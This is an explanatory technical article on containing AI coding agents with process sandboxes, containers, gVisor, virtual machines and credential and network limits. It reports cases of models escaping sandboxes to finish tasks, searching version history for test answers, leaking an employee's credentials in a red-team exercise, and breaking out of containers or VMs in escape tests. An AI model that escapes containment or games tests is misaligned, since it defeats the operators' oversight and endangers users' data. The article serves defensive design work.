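# Sandboxing and containment of AI agents, and how their environments are verified

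## What a sandbox for an AI agent is and what it protects against

A sandbox for an AI agent is an execution environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change and contact. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions such as shell commands, file edits and requests to other systems. Containment means using the environment to limit what an agent can do, regardless of its instructions or choices. Operating systems have kept untrusted programs apart since the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, and many of the mechanisms that contain agents today descend from that work. Agents differ from those earlier programs because no one has specified their actions in advance, and they take in text from strangers while they work.

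### The agent loop

Suppose a developer's web application fails its login tests, and she opens a coding agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the failures. Two programs handle the request. The model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, takes in text and produces text. The harness, an ordinary program on her laptop, sends the model her request with a list of available tools and acts on the model's replies.

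Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Each response from the model is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes the call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until a response arrives with no tool call in it. The documentation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes for its own agent software follows a very similar repair. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. Suppose the developer's repair also needs a missing library:

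| Step | What the model produces | Which program does the work | What that program touches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the tests | A shell command | The harness starts a shell, which starts the test runner | The project, with the developer's own permissions |
| Read two files | A read request | The harness | The laptop's disk |
| Install a package | A shell command | The shell starts a package manager, which may run the package's own set-up scripts | The disk and a package registry on the internet |
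| Edit the source | An edit request | The harness | The laptop's disk |
| Run the tests again | A shell command | The test runner, which now loads the new package | Anything the developer's account can reach |

The model only wrote text. The harness, or a program it started, carried out every action on the laptop. To install the package, the harness ran one short command, which started a process that downloaded and ran code neither the developer nor the model had read. Sandboxes attach to processes mainly because a restriction on the shell process and all its descendants applies to that code, while a rule about the text of tool calls applies only to the command.

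A sandbox may cover only some of these actions. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers that the user has connected have to enforce their own limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the same division in Inspect, its open-source testing framework. The framework's manual, AISI's *Sandboxing*, describes a file-listing tool whose own code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox, while the listing command it issues runs in the container. Switching off the container's network therefore restricts only the processes inside it, and a web search tool that runs outside still works. An agent described as running "in a sandbox with no network access" may still reach the network through such tools.

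### Blast radius, trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which describes the company's coding agent, says that without a sandbox the agent can run any command the user could run at the terminal. On a developer's work laptop, this gives it access to the project, the keys to the company's servers and perhaps a live customer database. An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose if it behaved as badly as its access allows. This definition covers the worst case regardless of how likely it is, and it doesn't separate lasting harms from those that can be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but a snapshot can't reverse a change to a remote database.

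A trust boundary is a line where requests or data pass from a part of the system the operator does not trust to a part the operator does, and so must be checked. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) draw three such boundaries for a general-purpose agent: between the outside network and the agent, between the agent's core and the resources the model can use directly, and between the agent and the host's files. In all four popular open-source agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so a boundary between the two would not stop much. They left out coding agents, saying that these run in more tightly controlled environments, so the result does not necessarily apply to a coding agent on a developer's laptop.

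The trusted computing base is the set of parts that all have to work for a security claim to hold. Butler Lampson defines it in similar words in *Making Untrusted Code Useful*, and adds that it needs to be small for anyone to have much evidence that the system is secure. For a coding agent in a container, it includes the processor, the host's kernel (the core of its operating system), the software that sets up the container, and whatever filters the network traffic. The model should be outside it. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system has to stay secure when a user falls for a trick. If only a sentence in the agent's instructions stops it from getting the developer's passwords, the model is part of the trusted computing base, even though nobody can audit a neural network line by line.

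### Three sources of harm and one limit

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the ways an agent can do harm by where the harm starts:

- User misuse: the person at the keyboard directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness.
- Model misbehaviour: the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox in order to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.
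- Outside attackers: someone reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connections. This includes prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where the agent will read it in order to redirect what it does.

The developer's cloud credentials could end up on a stranger's server in several ways. She might paste in a prompt that someone sent her, the model might upload her configuration to a debugging service while looking for the cause of the login failure, or the new package's documentation might contain a hidden instruction. A defence that works by judging intentions has to recognise each of these cases separately. In all of them, though, a process on the laptop opens a particular file and then connects to a particular address. File restrictions depend only on the path and network restrictions only on the destination, so they apply whatever the reason for the request. If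 the credentials never enter the sandbox, no process inside can send them anywhere.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise tested one prompt against one product, so the result is not a general failure rate. Anthropic's defences in the model work largely by comparing the agent's actions with what the user wants, which helps little when the user has typed the harmful request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic, which a sandbox can enforce, would have prevented the leak.

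Training, instructions and classifiers (smaller models that flag suspicious inputs or actions) reduce the other component of risk, the likelihood of a harmful action. Anthropic reports that on a public benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying. A classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run misses about 17% of those in which the agent oversteps its task. These rates may well keep improving, but making a harmful action less likely does not limit the damage when one happens.

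The damage an agent could do has also been growing. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Better models fail less often, which tempts people to give them more access. In April 2026, the company held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

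A sandbox can still fail. A file restriction is deterministic, meaning that the same request gets the same decision each time, but that decision can be wrong. Sandboxes are also software and can have bugs. Models that escape a sandbox to finish a task are evidence of this. Containment also doesn't protect whatever the agent is allowed to access. The coding agent must be able to write to the project to fix it, so it can also wreck it, and access restrictions don't prevent bad edits to files it is allowed to change.

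### Tooling, host and network

An agent's reach has several dimensions, and a sandbox can restrict one strictly and another poorly. In August 2025, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* introduced a protocol for choosing sandboxes that classifies isolation along three axes.

**Tooling** concerns which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. A coding agent with only read and edit tools could repair the login code but could not install the package or run the tests. Once the agent has a shell, restricting its other tools offers little protection, since a shell can do most of what they do.

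**Host** isolation concerns whether code in the sandbox can break out or compromise the underlying machine. Containers and virtual machines differ here because a container shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own.

**Network** concerns which outside systems the agent can interact with. The developer's agent needs the package registry and arguably nothing else.

A strong setting on one axis does not make up for a weak one on another. A virtual machine with open internet access protects the laptop but still lets the agent post the company's source code anywhere. The axes also depend on each other, because code that breaks out to the host will often have the host's network connection, and the sandbox's network rules then no longer matter. AISI lets the people responsible for each evaluation choose the level, and its toolkit offers options from ordinary containers to virtual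 machines for high-risk work. When it published the toolkit, AISI was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, though it was also running tests of deliberate escape.

The scheme comes from evaluations, where the operator fills the sandbox with test material and loses little if the agent destroys it. The developer's case is harder because her sandbox holds the real source code and perhaps real credentials. What she puts in the sandbox therefore matters at least as much as how well it is isolated.

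### From the confinement problem to AI boxing

The theory of sandboxing begins with Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to the customer's other files does not help, because the program needs the private data to do its job. Lampson noted that the program could write the data to a file its owner can read, send it to another process, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that a second program could read a message by measuring the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because it was not intended to carry information.

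Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since the ban would have to include requests to the operating system, where even innocent-looking ones can leak. He proposed a more workable rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The package manager and set-up scripts on the developer's laptop therefore belong inside the sandbox, because the agent started them. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it to find and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where closing a covert channel is impractical, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

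His model doesn't fully fit AI agents. He was concerned only with leaks, but an agent can also delete things. He also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, whereas coding agents now commonly save notes between sessions.

Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The most directly relevant to sandboxes is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. This rule is still easy to break, and between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before the user had said whether to trust that folder. Another principle, that access should be based on permission rather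 than exclusion, underlies the allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused.

A separate debate, mostly among philosophers and futurists, was about whether anyone could "box" a machine much more intelligent than its keepers. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was intrinsically impractical, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its masters would, over years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that happened to set it free. Others proposed an oracle, a system restricted to answering questions. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), classed boxing as a method of capability control and recommended such methods only as a supplement to giving the system acceptable goals. Anthropic's engineers instead put containment first and the model's behaviour second. The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom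 had a hypothetical superintelligence in mind and the engineers were writing about products already in use. Still, a developer's coding agent starts out with a shell, which gives it more access than the boxed oracle, which had little more than a text channel to a human reader.

The remaining practical difficulty is getting evidence that a sandbox works. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Suppose a vendor tells the developer that its agent runs in an isolated container with no access to her credentials. She needs to know what each control the vendor names would guarantee if it were in force, and she needs a way to check, from outside the vendor's machines, whether it is.

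## Separating the agent's code from the host machine

The vendor's "isolated container" is one of several kinds of boundary between an agent's code and the host machine. They differ mainly in which program handles the code's requests, such as a request to open a file. A program cannot read a disk by itself, so it makes a system call that passes the kernel a path, such as the location of the developer's cloud credentials. The kernel looks up the path, checks whether the program may have the file, and returns either an error or a file descriptor, a number the program uses for later reads and writes. On a laptop with no sandbox, the kernel checks only the developer's own permissions, so the agent gets the credentials.

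### Process sandboxes and containers

A process sandbox uses the host's own kernel to enforce extra rules on one process and all its descendants. macOS includes Seatbelt for this purpose. Linux has several mechanisms that people combine. Bubblewrap starts a program with a rearranged view of the disk that shows only the folders the operator included. Landlock, a kernel feature, restricts a process to a list of permitted folders. Seccomp filters work on the type of system call. They can stop a process from loading new code into the kernel, for example, but they can't allow or block a call based on a file path, because the process passes only the path's address in memory and the filter can't read what is stored there.

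A helper program could read a file path from the agent's memory to check it, but the path might change before the kernel uses it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) avoids this by dividing the work. Landlock enforces the fixed rules about paths, so the kernel checks the file it is opening. Seccomp blocks dangerous types of call. A supervising process handles only the decisions that must be made while the program runs, such as whether it may contact a particular address. It can also divert the agent's writes into a separate copy of the files, which the developer can inspect and then accept or discard. The rules worked as specified in ten checks, including an attempt to read outside the permitted folders, but Wang and Zheng did not test them against an attacker.

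The trusted computing base of a process sandbox contains the whole host kernel and the program that sets the rules. An agent that takes complete control of its own process still cannot open credentials that the rules block, because the rules are in the kernel's memory. If the agent takes control of the host's kernel, no protection remains. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, where hostile customers share hardware. The sandbox can also fail without a kernel flaw. In Claude Code, as Anthropic points out, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run unsandboxed.

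In a container, the host's kernel still handles the request, but it looks up the path in the container's own set of folders. The credentials file isn't there unless someone has shared the developer's home folder with the container. Linux creates this separate view with namespaces, which give a group of processes its own files, process list and network connections. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time those processes can use.

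An agent that becomes root (the all-powerful administrator account) in a container still sees only the container's files, provided that the operator granted no extra privileges and the kernel has no flaw the agent can exploit. The first condition is hard to meet for coding agents, which routinely need to build and start their own containers. Docker acknowledges in *Why MicroVMs* (2026) that doing this inside an ordinary container requires elevated privileges that undermine the isolation.

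Process sandboxes and containers limit which system calls an agent can make, but the host's kernel still carries out the calls that remain, and a bug in any of them is a possible way out. The developers of gVisor, a competing sandbox, describe a program confined this way as one system call away from compromising the host. They add that a system call filter gives real protection only when it is closely fitted to one program. This is close to impossible for a coding agent, because nobody knows in advance which programs it will run. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) analyzed seven published container-escape flaws from 2022 to 2024 and concluded from that analysis that giving each workload its own kernel would have stopped all seven. They work for Edera, which makes a hypervisor for this purpose.

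### Adding a second kernel

gVisor keeps the container format but puts another kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements the Linux system-call interface in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When the agent's code asks to open a file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, as the list of running processes does, the Sentry produces it from its own records. For a file on the host it turns to a helper process, the Gofer, which opens files in the folders the operator has shared and passes back a descriptor. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry cannot open host files itself unless an option named directfs is on.

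Root inside gVisor controls only the Sentry's imitation of Linux. For this reason, Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run an agent's container as root and do not count it as a risk. An agent that used a flaw to take over the Sentry would control a process that the host's kernel confines with seccomp filters and, in the standard design, an empty view of the disk. To get further, it would need a separate flaw, this one in the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry. gVisor does not protect against leaks through shared processor hardware, flaws in the software that launches containers, or misuse of anything the operator lets the sandbox reach.

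A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, and the guest kernel handles the request. It finds the path on a virtual disk and requests numbered blocks of data from that disk. This makes the processor pause the guest and pass control to the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A companion program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, then reads the blocks from an ordinary file, so the host never receives a path. If the credentials are neither on the virtual disk nor in a folder shared with the guest, no request from the guest can refer to them.

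A full virtual machine and a microVM differ mainly in how much hardware the monitor imitates. QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor, can emulate a great range of devices. Firecracker, which AWS wrote for its cloud services, provides a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Each imitated device is code on the host that the guest can send data to, so fewer devices leave fewer places for a flaw. *Firecracker* (2020) also reports a lower memory overhead, about 3 MB per machine compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer puts Firecracker itself into a process sandbox. Kata Containers takes a different approach to isolation, running each ordinary container in its own lightweight virtual machine.

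Virtual machines do not necessarily remove the host's kernel from the trusted computing base. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of that kernel, so Moore and Zenla count the whole kernel as trusted, although the agent's code can reach much less of it. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor below full virtualisation because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers, however, argue more generally that a virtual machine is as safe as the code it exposes, and that some device emulation in the host kernel is more complex than a simple system call. Both arguments are sound, so the security of a virtual machine depends largely on which monitor it uses and which devices are enabled.

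### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime, such as the one in a web browser, checks and translates before running. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls directly. It can call only the functions its runtime supplies, so it can open a file only if the runtime supplies a function for opening files, and then usually only within folders the operator has named. The runtime makes the actual system call on the host. Even an agent that controls everything inside the program can reach the host only through those functions, as long as the runtime's checks and translation have no flaws.

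V8, the Chrome browser engine that several sandbox services build on, has security bugs more often than mature hypervisors do, and Docker considers these flaws a serious concern. The more immediate problem for the developer's coding agent is that it has to install a system package and run shell commands, and a WebAssembly sandbox allows neither. Such a sandbox suits small plug-ins and single functions compiled for it.

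### What the boundaries cost

| Boundary | What answers the request to open a file | What must work correctly | What remains if the agent has full rights inside | Start-up time | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The host kernel, after extra checks | The host kernel and the program that sets the rules | The rules, while the host kernel is sound | 5 to 30 ms | Single commands on a developer's machine |
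| Container | The host kernel, within the container's own folders | The host kernel and the container software | Separate files and processes, if the container has no extra privileges and the host kernel is sound | 0.3 to 0.6 s | Ordinary cloud software and lower-risk agent tests |
| gVisor | The Sentry, with the Gofer for host files | The Sentry and Gofer, backed by the host kernel's filters | No root rights on the host; a captured Sentry still meets the host's filters | 0.2 to 0.7 s | Servers running code from many users |
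| MicroVM | The guest kernel | The processor, the hypervisor and a small monitor | The limits on memory, disks and network links set on the host | 0.1 to 0.15 s for the machine alone, 1.9 to 2.4 s with a container in it | Hostile code from many customers |
| Full virtual machine | The guest kernel | The processor, the hypervisor, firmware and a large monitor | The same limits, with more host code exposed | About 6.5 s | Whole desktops and servers |
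| WebAssembly | The runtime, through functions it supplies | The runtime and the host kernel | Only the supplied functions | Fast, but without a comparable figure | Plug-ins and single functions |

The measurements behind these times do not agree well. Wang and Zheng list about 100 ms for Firecracker, 200 ms for gVisor and 300 ms for Docker without root privileges. Moore and Zenla, timing everything on one server with the software already downloaded, got 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. Most of the gap for Firecracker arises because the fast figures cover the boot of the virtual machine, while Moore and Zenla waited until a container was running inside it. The figure for a full virtual machine comes from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) and covers QEMU, its firmware and a Linux guest.

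How much startup time matters depends on how often an agent needs a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng consider a harness that creates one for every command, and an agent can issue dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Docker's 0.57 seconds would take up 17 seconds of each minute, while Sandlock's 5 milliseconds would take up 0.15 seconds. A harness that keeps a single sandbox for the whole session has the delay only once. *AgentBound* (2025) put agents' tool servers into containers, which added 150 to 300 milliseconds on macOS and up to 400 milliseconds on Debian Linux. It treated the delay as negligible because an agent calls the same server many times.

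Preparing software packages often takes longer than setting up the boundary that isolates the agent. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python libraries on a machine that had none of the files stored. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer containing the libraries. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of memory from a sandbox that had already loaded a library, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Preparing everything in advance is difficult, though, because agents decide what they need as they work. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded more packages after its first turn.

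How much a running sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor calculates as fast as Docker but is slow at system calls because it intercepts each one. In Moore and Zenla's test of a simple web server, Docker took 15 ms and gVisor took 220 ms. Kata and Firecracker made system calls quickly because a guest kernel handles most of them inside the virtual machine. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to a coding agent's work. Edera's own system took 5% longer than Docker to do this, and it beat both gVisor and Kata by more than half.

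Users will notice less of this slowdown than the figures suggest, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model. For long tasks, speed is therefore little reason to choose weaker isolation. *Airlock* (2026) ran the general-purpose agent OpenClaw in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the host. Computing time on the machine rose by 33% per task, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the time from request to answer rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls made up over 70% of it.

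### Controls outside the guest and nested sandboxes

A kernel keeps every rule it enforces in its own memory. An agent that becomes root in a virtual machine can switch off the guest's firewall and remount read-only folders as writable. If it can also load code into the guest kernel, it can rewrite any rule that kernel enforces. It still can't change which disks and network links the virtual machine has, because those settings are in the host's memory. The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through tables that the hypervisor controls, and no entry in those tables leads to the host's own memory. To change a rule enforced outside the guest, the agent has to break the hypervisor or the monitor, and guest root gives it no authority over either.

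Anthropic designed its desktop agent Cowork around the distinction between controls inside and outside the guest kernel. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in its virtual machine, two operate outside the guest kernel and would keep working even if the agent had root access. Anthropic deliberately kept the four inside the guest minimal. When assessing a vendor's list of controls, it therefore matters where each one runs, because an agent with root access can disable even a long list of guest-side rules at once.

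Evaluators put one sandbox inside another for the same reason. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a test in which a model is told to break out of a container. The evaluators have to expect some attempts to succeed, so they run each container inside a hardened virtual machine, which keeps a model that gets out of the container cut off from real infrastructure. In these tests, advanced models often broke out of containers that had common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios.

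Nesting helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. A container within a container adds little protection against a kernel flaw, because both use the same kernel. A container within a virtual machine puts two separate pieces of software between the agent and the host. Firecracker's jailer reverses the order by running the virtual machine monitor in a process sandbox on the host, so a guest that took over the monitor would still be inside that sandbox. Nesting also helps when agents need to run their own containers. Perot and Chen run Docker inside gVisor, so the privileges Docker needs exist only within the sandbox. To make this work, they had to allow more kinds of network traffic than gVisor does by default, and each addition exposes more code.

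### Guillotine, a hypervisor designed for hostile AI

All these boundaries come from ordinary computing, where the worst attacker anyone planned for was a person. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) designed *Guillotine* to contain a deployed model that may study its own sandbox in order to leave it. They published the design at a workshop on operating systems and have not built it. Unlike the sandboxes above, which enclose the commands an agent runs, Guillotine would enclose the model itself, on the servers that compute its outputs.

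On a normal processor, the guest and the hypervisor take turns on the same cores and leave traces in the same caches. A guest can sometimes learn about the hypervisor by measuring those traces, a modern form of Lampson's covert channel. Guillotine would use separate hardware, with some cores running only the model, others running only the hypervisor, and no wiring from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core could still pause a model core, read and alter its memory, clear its caches or cut its power. It could also stop the model from creating new executable code, in case the model tries to improve itself.

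To open a file, the model would write a request into a small shared region of memory and signal a hypervisor core. The core would examine the request, perform it if it seemed reasonable and put the result in the shared region. Mickens and colleagues call this procedure a port, and it would also apply to networks and the graphics processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. The hypervisor could therefore log everything that goes in or out. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems so that contained models could not work together.

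Six levels of isolation would be available:

1. Standard: the model works normally through its ports.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some ports or records more.
3. Severed: all ports close, but the cores keep running so that people can inspect the model.
4. Offline: the cores lose power and machinery disconnects the cables.
5. Decapitation: the machinery damages the cables, so someone must replace them before a restart.
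6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

Seven administrators would share control. Three could tighten the isolation, but loosening it would take five, which guards against a model that has persuaded a few of them. The hypervisor's software could move to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. The system would go offline if it lost contact with the administrators' console. Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require the most dangerous models to run on such systems, with in-person inspections and reduced liability for companies that comply.

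The trusted computing base would include the special chips, the physical safeguards and the hypervisor's software, which is meant to be mathematically verified. It would also include a detector that decides when the model is misbehaving, which the design treats as a black box. This is a large gap because levels two to six depend on someone or something noticing a problem, and a model that behaved well until it had a useful port open would stay at level one. A model with a network port can also ask another computer to run code, and that computer would need its own sandbox. Guillotine needs processors that nobody makes, and there is no prototype on which to measure the overhead of routing every graphics request through a second set of cores. The separation of cores and the biased voting rule look like its most useful ideas, and operators could adopt the voting rule today.

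### Whether an ordinary virtual machine is enough

In May 2026, Anthropic reviewed two years of agent products and reported that its standard components, including hypervisors, seccomp filters and gVisor, had been dependable. The weak points were the parts its own engineers had built around them, such as the filter for outgoing traffic. Anthropic advises others to be wary of custom components, arguing that established ones have survived far more attacks.

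Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) argues that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The company reached this conclusion after one of its security researchers tested GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with such skills. In September, the security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the finding, introducing it with the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

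Anthropic's evidence comes from products in use. It covers a great deal of activity, but few of the people or models involved needed to attack a hypervisor, because easier routes existed. A component that is reliable under those conditions could still fail against a determined specialist. Trail of Bits instead ran a test with one researcher, one machine and an agent assigned to escape. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, so it may have been able to learn more about the host than a contained agent could. The test shows what such a model can do when someone tells it to escape and gives it time, but not how often an agent fixing login tests would try.

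The findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Trail of Bits ran the same agent against Firecracker, and it did not escape, though the researcher acknowledged that it might have with more time. This supports the argument from gVisor's developers that the exposed code matters more than the use of virtualisation. It also limits how far Anthropic's advice applies. Years of use are good evidence that code can withstand the attackers of those years, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a model able to search old code for new flaws at low cost. New code is not obviously safer. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for its agent sandboxes because Firecracker does not run on macOS or Windows, and it promises strong isolation with no trade-off. By Anthropic's standard, the monitor is still too new to justify that claim.

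If the developer uses an ordinary coding model for the login repair and no one directs it to break out, a process sandbox or a general-purpose virtual machine still removes most of the danger to her laptop. An organisation that runs models with strong hacking skills, or lets strangers direct them, should assume that an ordinary virtual machine may fail. Trail of Bits recommends a security-focused virtual machine monitor with few features, such as Firecracker, on a host that receives updates quickly, since slow-moving Linux distributions can lag behind published fixes. It also advises operators to grant as little network access and as few credentials as possible, log and watch what the agent does, limit how long it can work, and start each task in a fresh environment.

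## Limiting files, credentials and network access

Even a flawless virtual machine protects only the host. The safety of the developer's source code, her cloud credentials and the customer database depends on what she puts inside the virtual machine and which connections she leaves open.

### Sharing only chosen folders

Mounting a folder makes it appear inside a sandbox. In its desktop agent Cowork, Anthropic mounts the work folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's own settings, and nothing else from the host. Cowork offers three modes:

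- **Read-only:** the agent can open files but not change them, which is enough to review code or answer questions about it.
- **Read-write:** the agent can create, change and delete files.
- **Read-write without delete:** the agent can create and change files but not remove them.

The no-delete mode protects less than its name suggests, because a program that can write to a file can usually also empty it. Unwanted writes are also reported more often than deletions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described real harm or a working attack, 44% were unwanted writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaked secrets. Where the reports gave enough detail, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, and 40% of users could not fully recover what they had lost. People report disasters more readily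 than near misses, so the figures show the kinds of damage agents do rather than how often they do it. Mounting only the project folder would have prevented most of the harm outside it.

An agent with read-only access can still leak secrets. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that often contain them, such as private keys, package registry settings and environment files with database passwords. It suggests removing these files before mounting the folder, or copying only the source files the agent needs. The developer's web application has to log in to its database, so her project folder may well contain such a file.

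An agent that can write files inside a sandbox can leave code that later runs outside it. For example, Git, the version control program most developers use, can run scripts called hooks when someone saves a change. If the agent writes a hook, the developer may later run it outside the sandbox with her own permissions. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime therefore blocks writes to hooks, shell startup files and some of the agent's own settings, even when the rest of the project is writable. It cannot block writes to tests and build scripts, which the developer will also run, because the agent has to edit them.

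A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and one inside a permitted folder can point outside it. Anthropic warns that the software has to follow the link and then check the resulting path.

Operators can also give the agent files that can be safely discarded. A temporary file system exists only in memory and disappears when the container stops. An overlay file system shows the agent the real files but keeps its changes in a separate layer for the developer to review, much as Sandlock does. A temporary file system suits tests, where only the score matters. The login repair needs an overlay or something similar, because the developer wants to keep the result.

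### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot lets an operator return to an earlier point without discarding the whole session. Developers usually rely on Git for this, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files within one project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete. They built a file system, YoloFS, that stores every change separately from the real files and takes a snapshot after each command. The agent sees a list of what the command changed and can go back to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make changes permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so they were left for the user to reject. Agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without YoloFS.

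Restoring only the files can leave a sandbox inconsistent, because a running program may still have in memory the contents of files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves files and memory together. Its file system has read-only layers with one writable layer on top. A checkpoint makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty writable one, and a rollback switches back to the older set of layers. For memory, DeltaBox makes a frozen copy of the agent's process that at first shares its memory with the original, and a rollback starts a new process from that copy. This is fast because little changes between steps. In the paper's coding tasks, an average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory.

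Each DeltaBox checkpoint took 10.83 ms of work, done while the agent was waiting for its model, and a rollback took 1.86 ms on average. On the same workload, E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, needed 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore. Dong and colleagues wanted this speed for search and training, where an agent tries many alternatives from one starting point. DeltaBox is less complete as a safety measure, because a rollback covers the agent's process and the project it is working on, but not other files in the virtual machine or the guest kernel. DeltaBox also stores its checkpoints inside the guest, so an agent with root access there could presumably destroy them.

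In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do. The system runs commands on a safe list immediately, refuses those on a dangerous list, and copies the whole workspace before running any other command. It restores the copy if the command ends with an error and discards it if the command succeeds.

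In a small test with 20 attempts in each category, the system blocked every command on the dangerous list and reversed every failure. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, which is 39% longer, although Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%. A more serious problem is that the system restores only after a command returns an error, so the perfect reversal rate covers only those failures. If a command deletes the wrong folder without an error, the system counts it as a success and discards the only copy.

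These designs are hard to compare with other defences. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found none that tested an isolation design and an access-control design on the same benchmark.

Rolling back a sandbox does not undo effects outside it, such as a sent email, a write to a remote database or a leaked password. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat harmless operations such as package downloads, but that undoing a database write needs help from the database. The remote service might support transactions, the harness might hold back outgoing requests until the work is final, or a second request might cancel the first. Yan gives the example of shutting down a cloud server that the agent started before its task failed. Even if a cancelling request restores a system's state, it cannot make leaked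 information secret again. For this reason, the design described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) disables outbound network access while it tries each command in a container, though it still records where the command tried to connect. It then reports the command's effects before anyone approves it.

### Keeping credentials outside

The owner of a leaked secret can revoke it, but this is harder for a master key that a dozen services share than for a token that serves one session. Operators therefore keep long-lived secrets outside the sandbox and give the agent a substitute. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets, and the virtual machine gets a session token with narrower rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own access. Docker's agent sandboxes have a similar arrangement. With agents that support it,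 the user signs in on the host and the resulting token never enters the sandbox.

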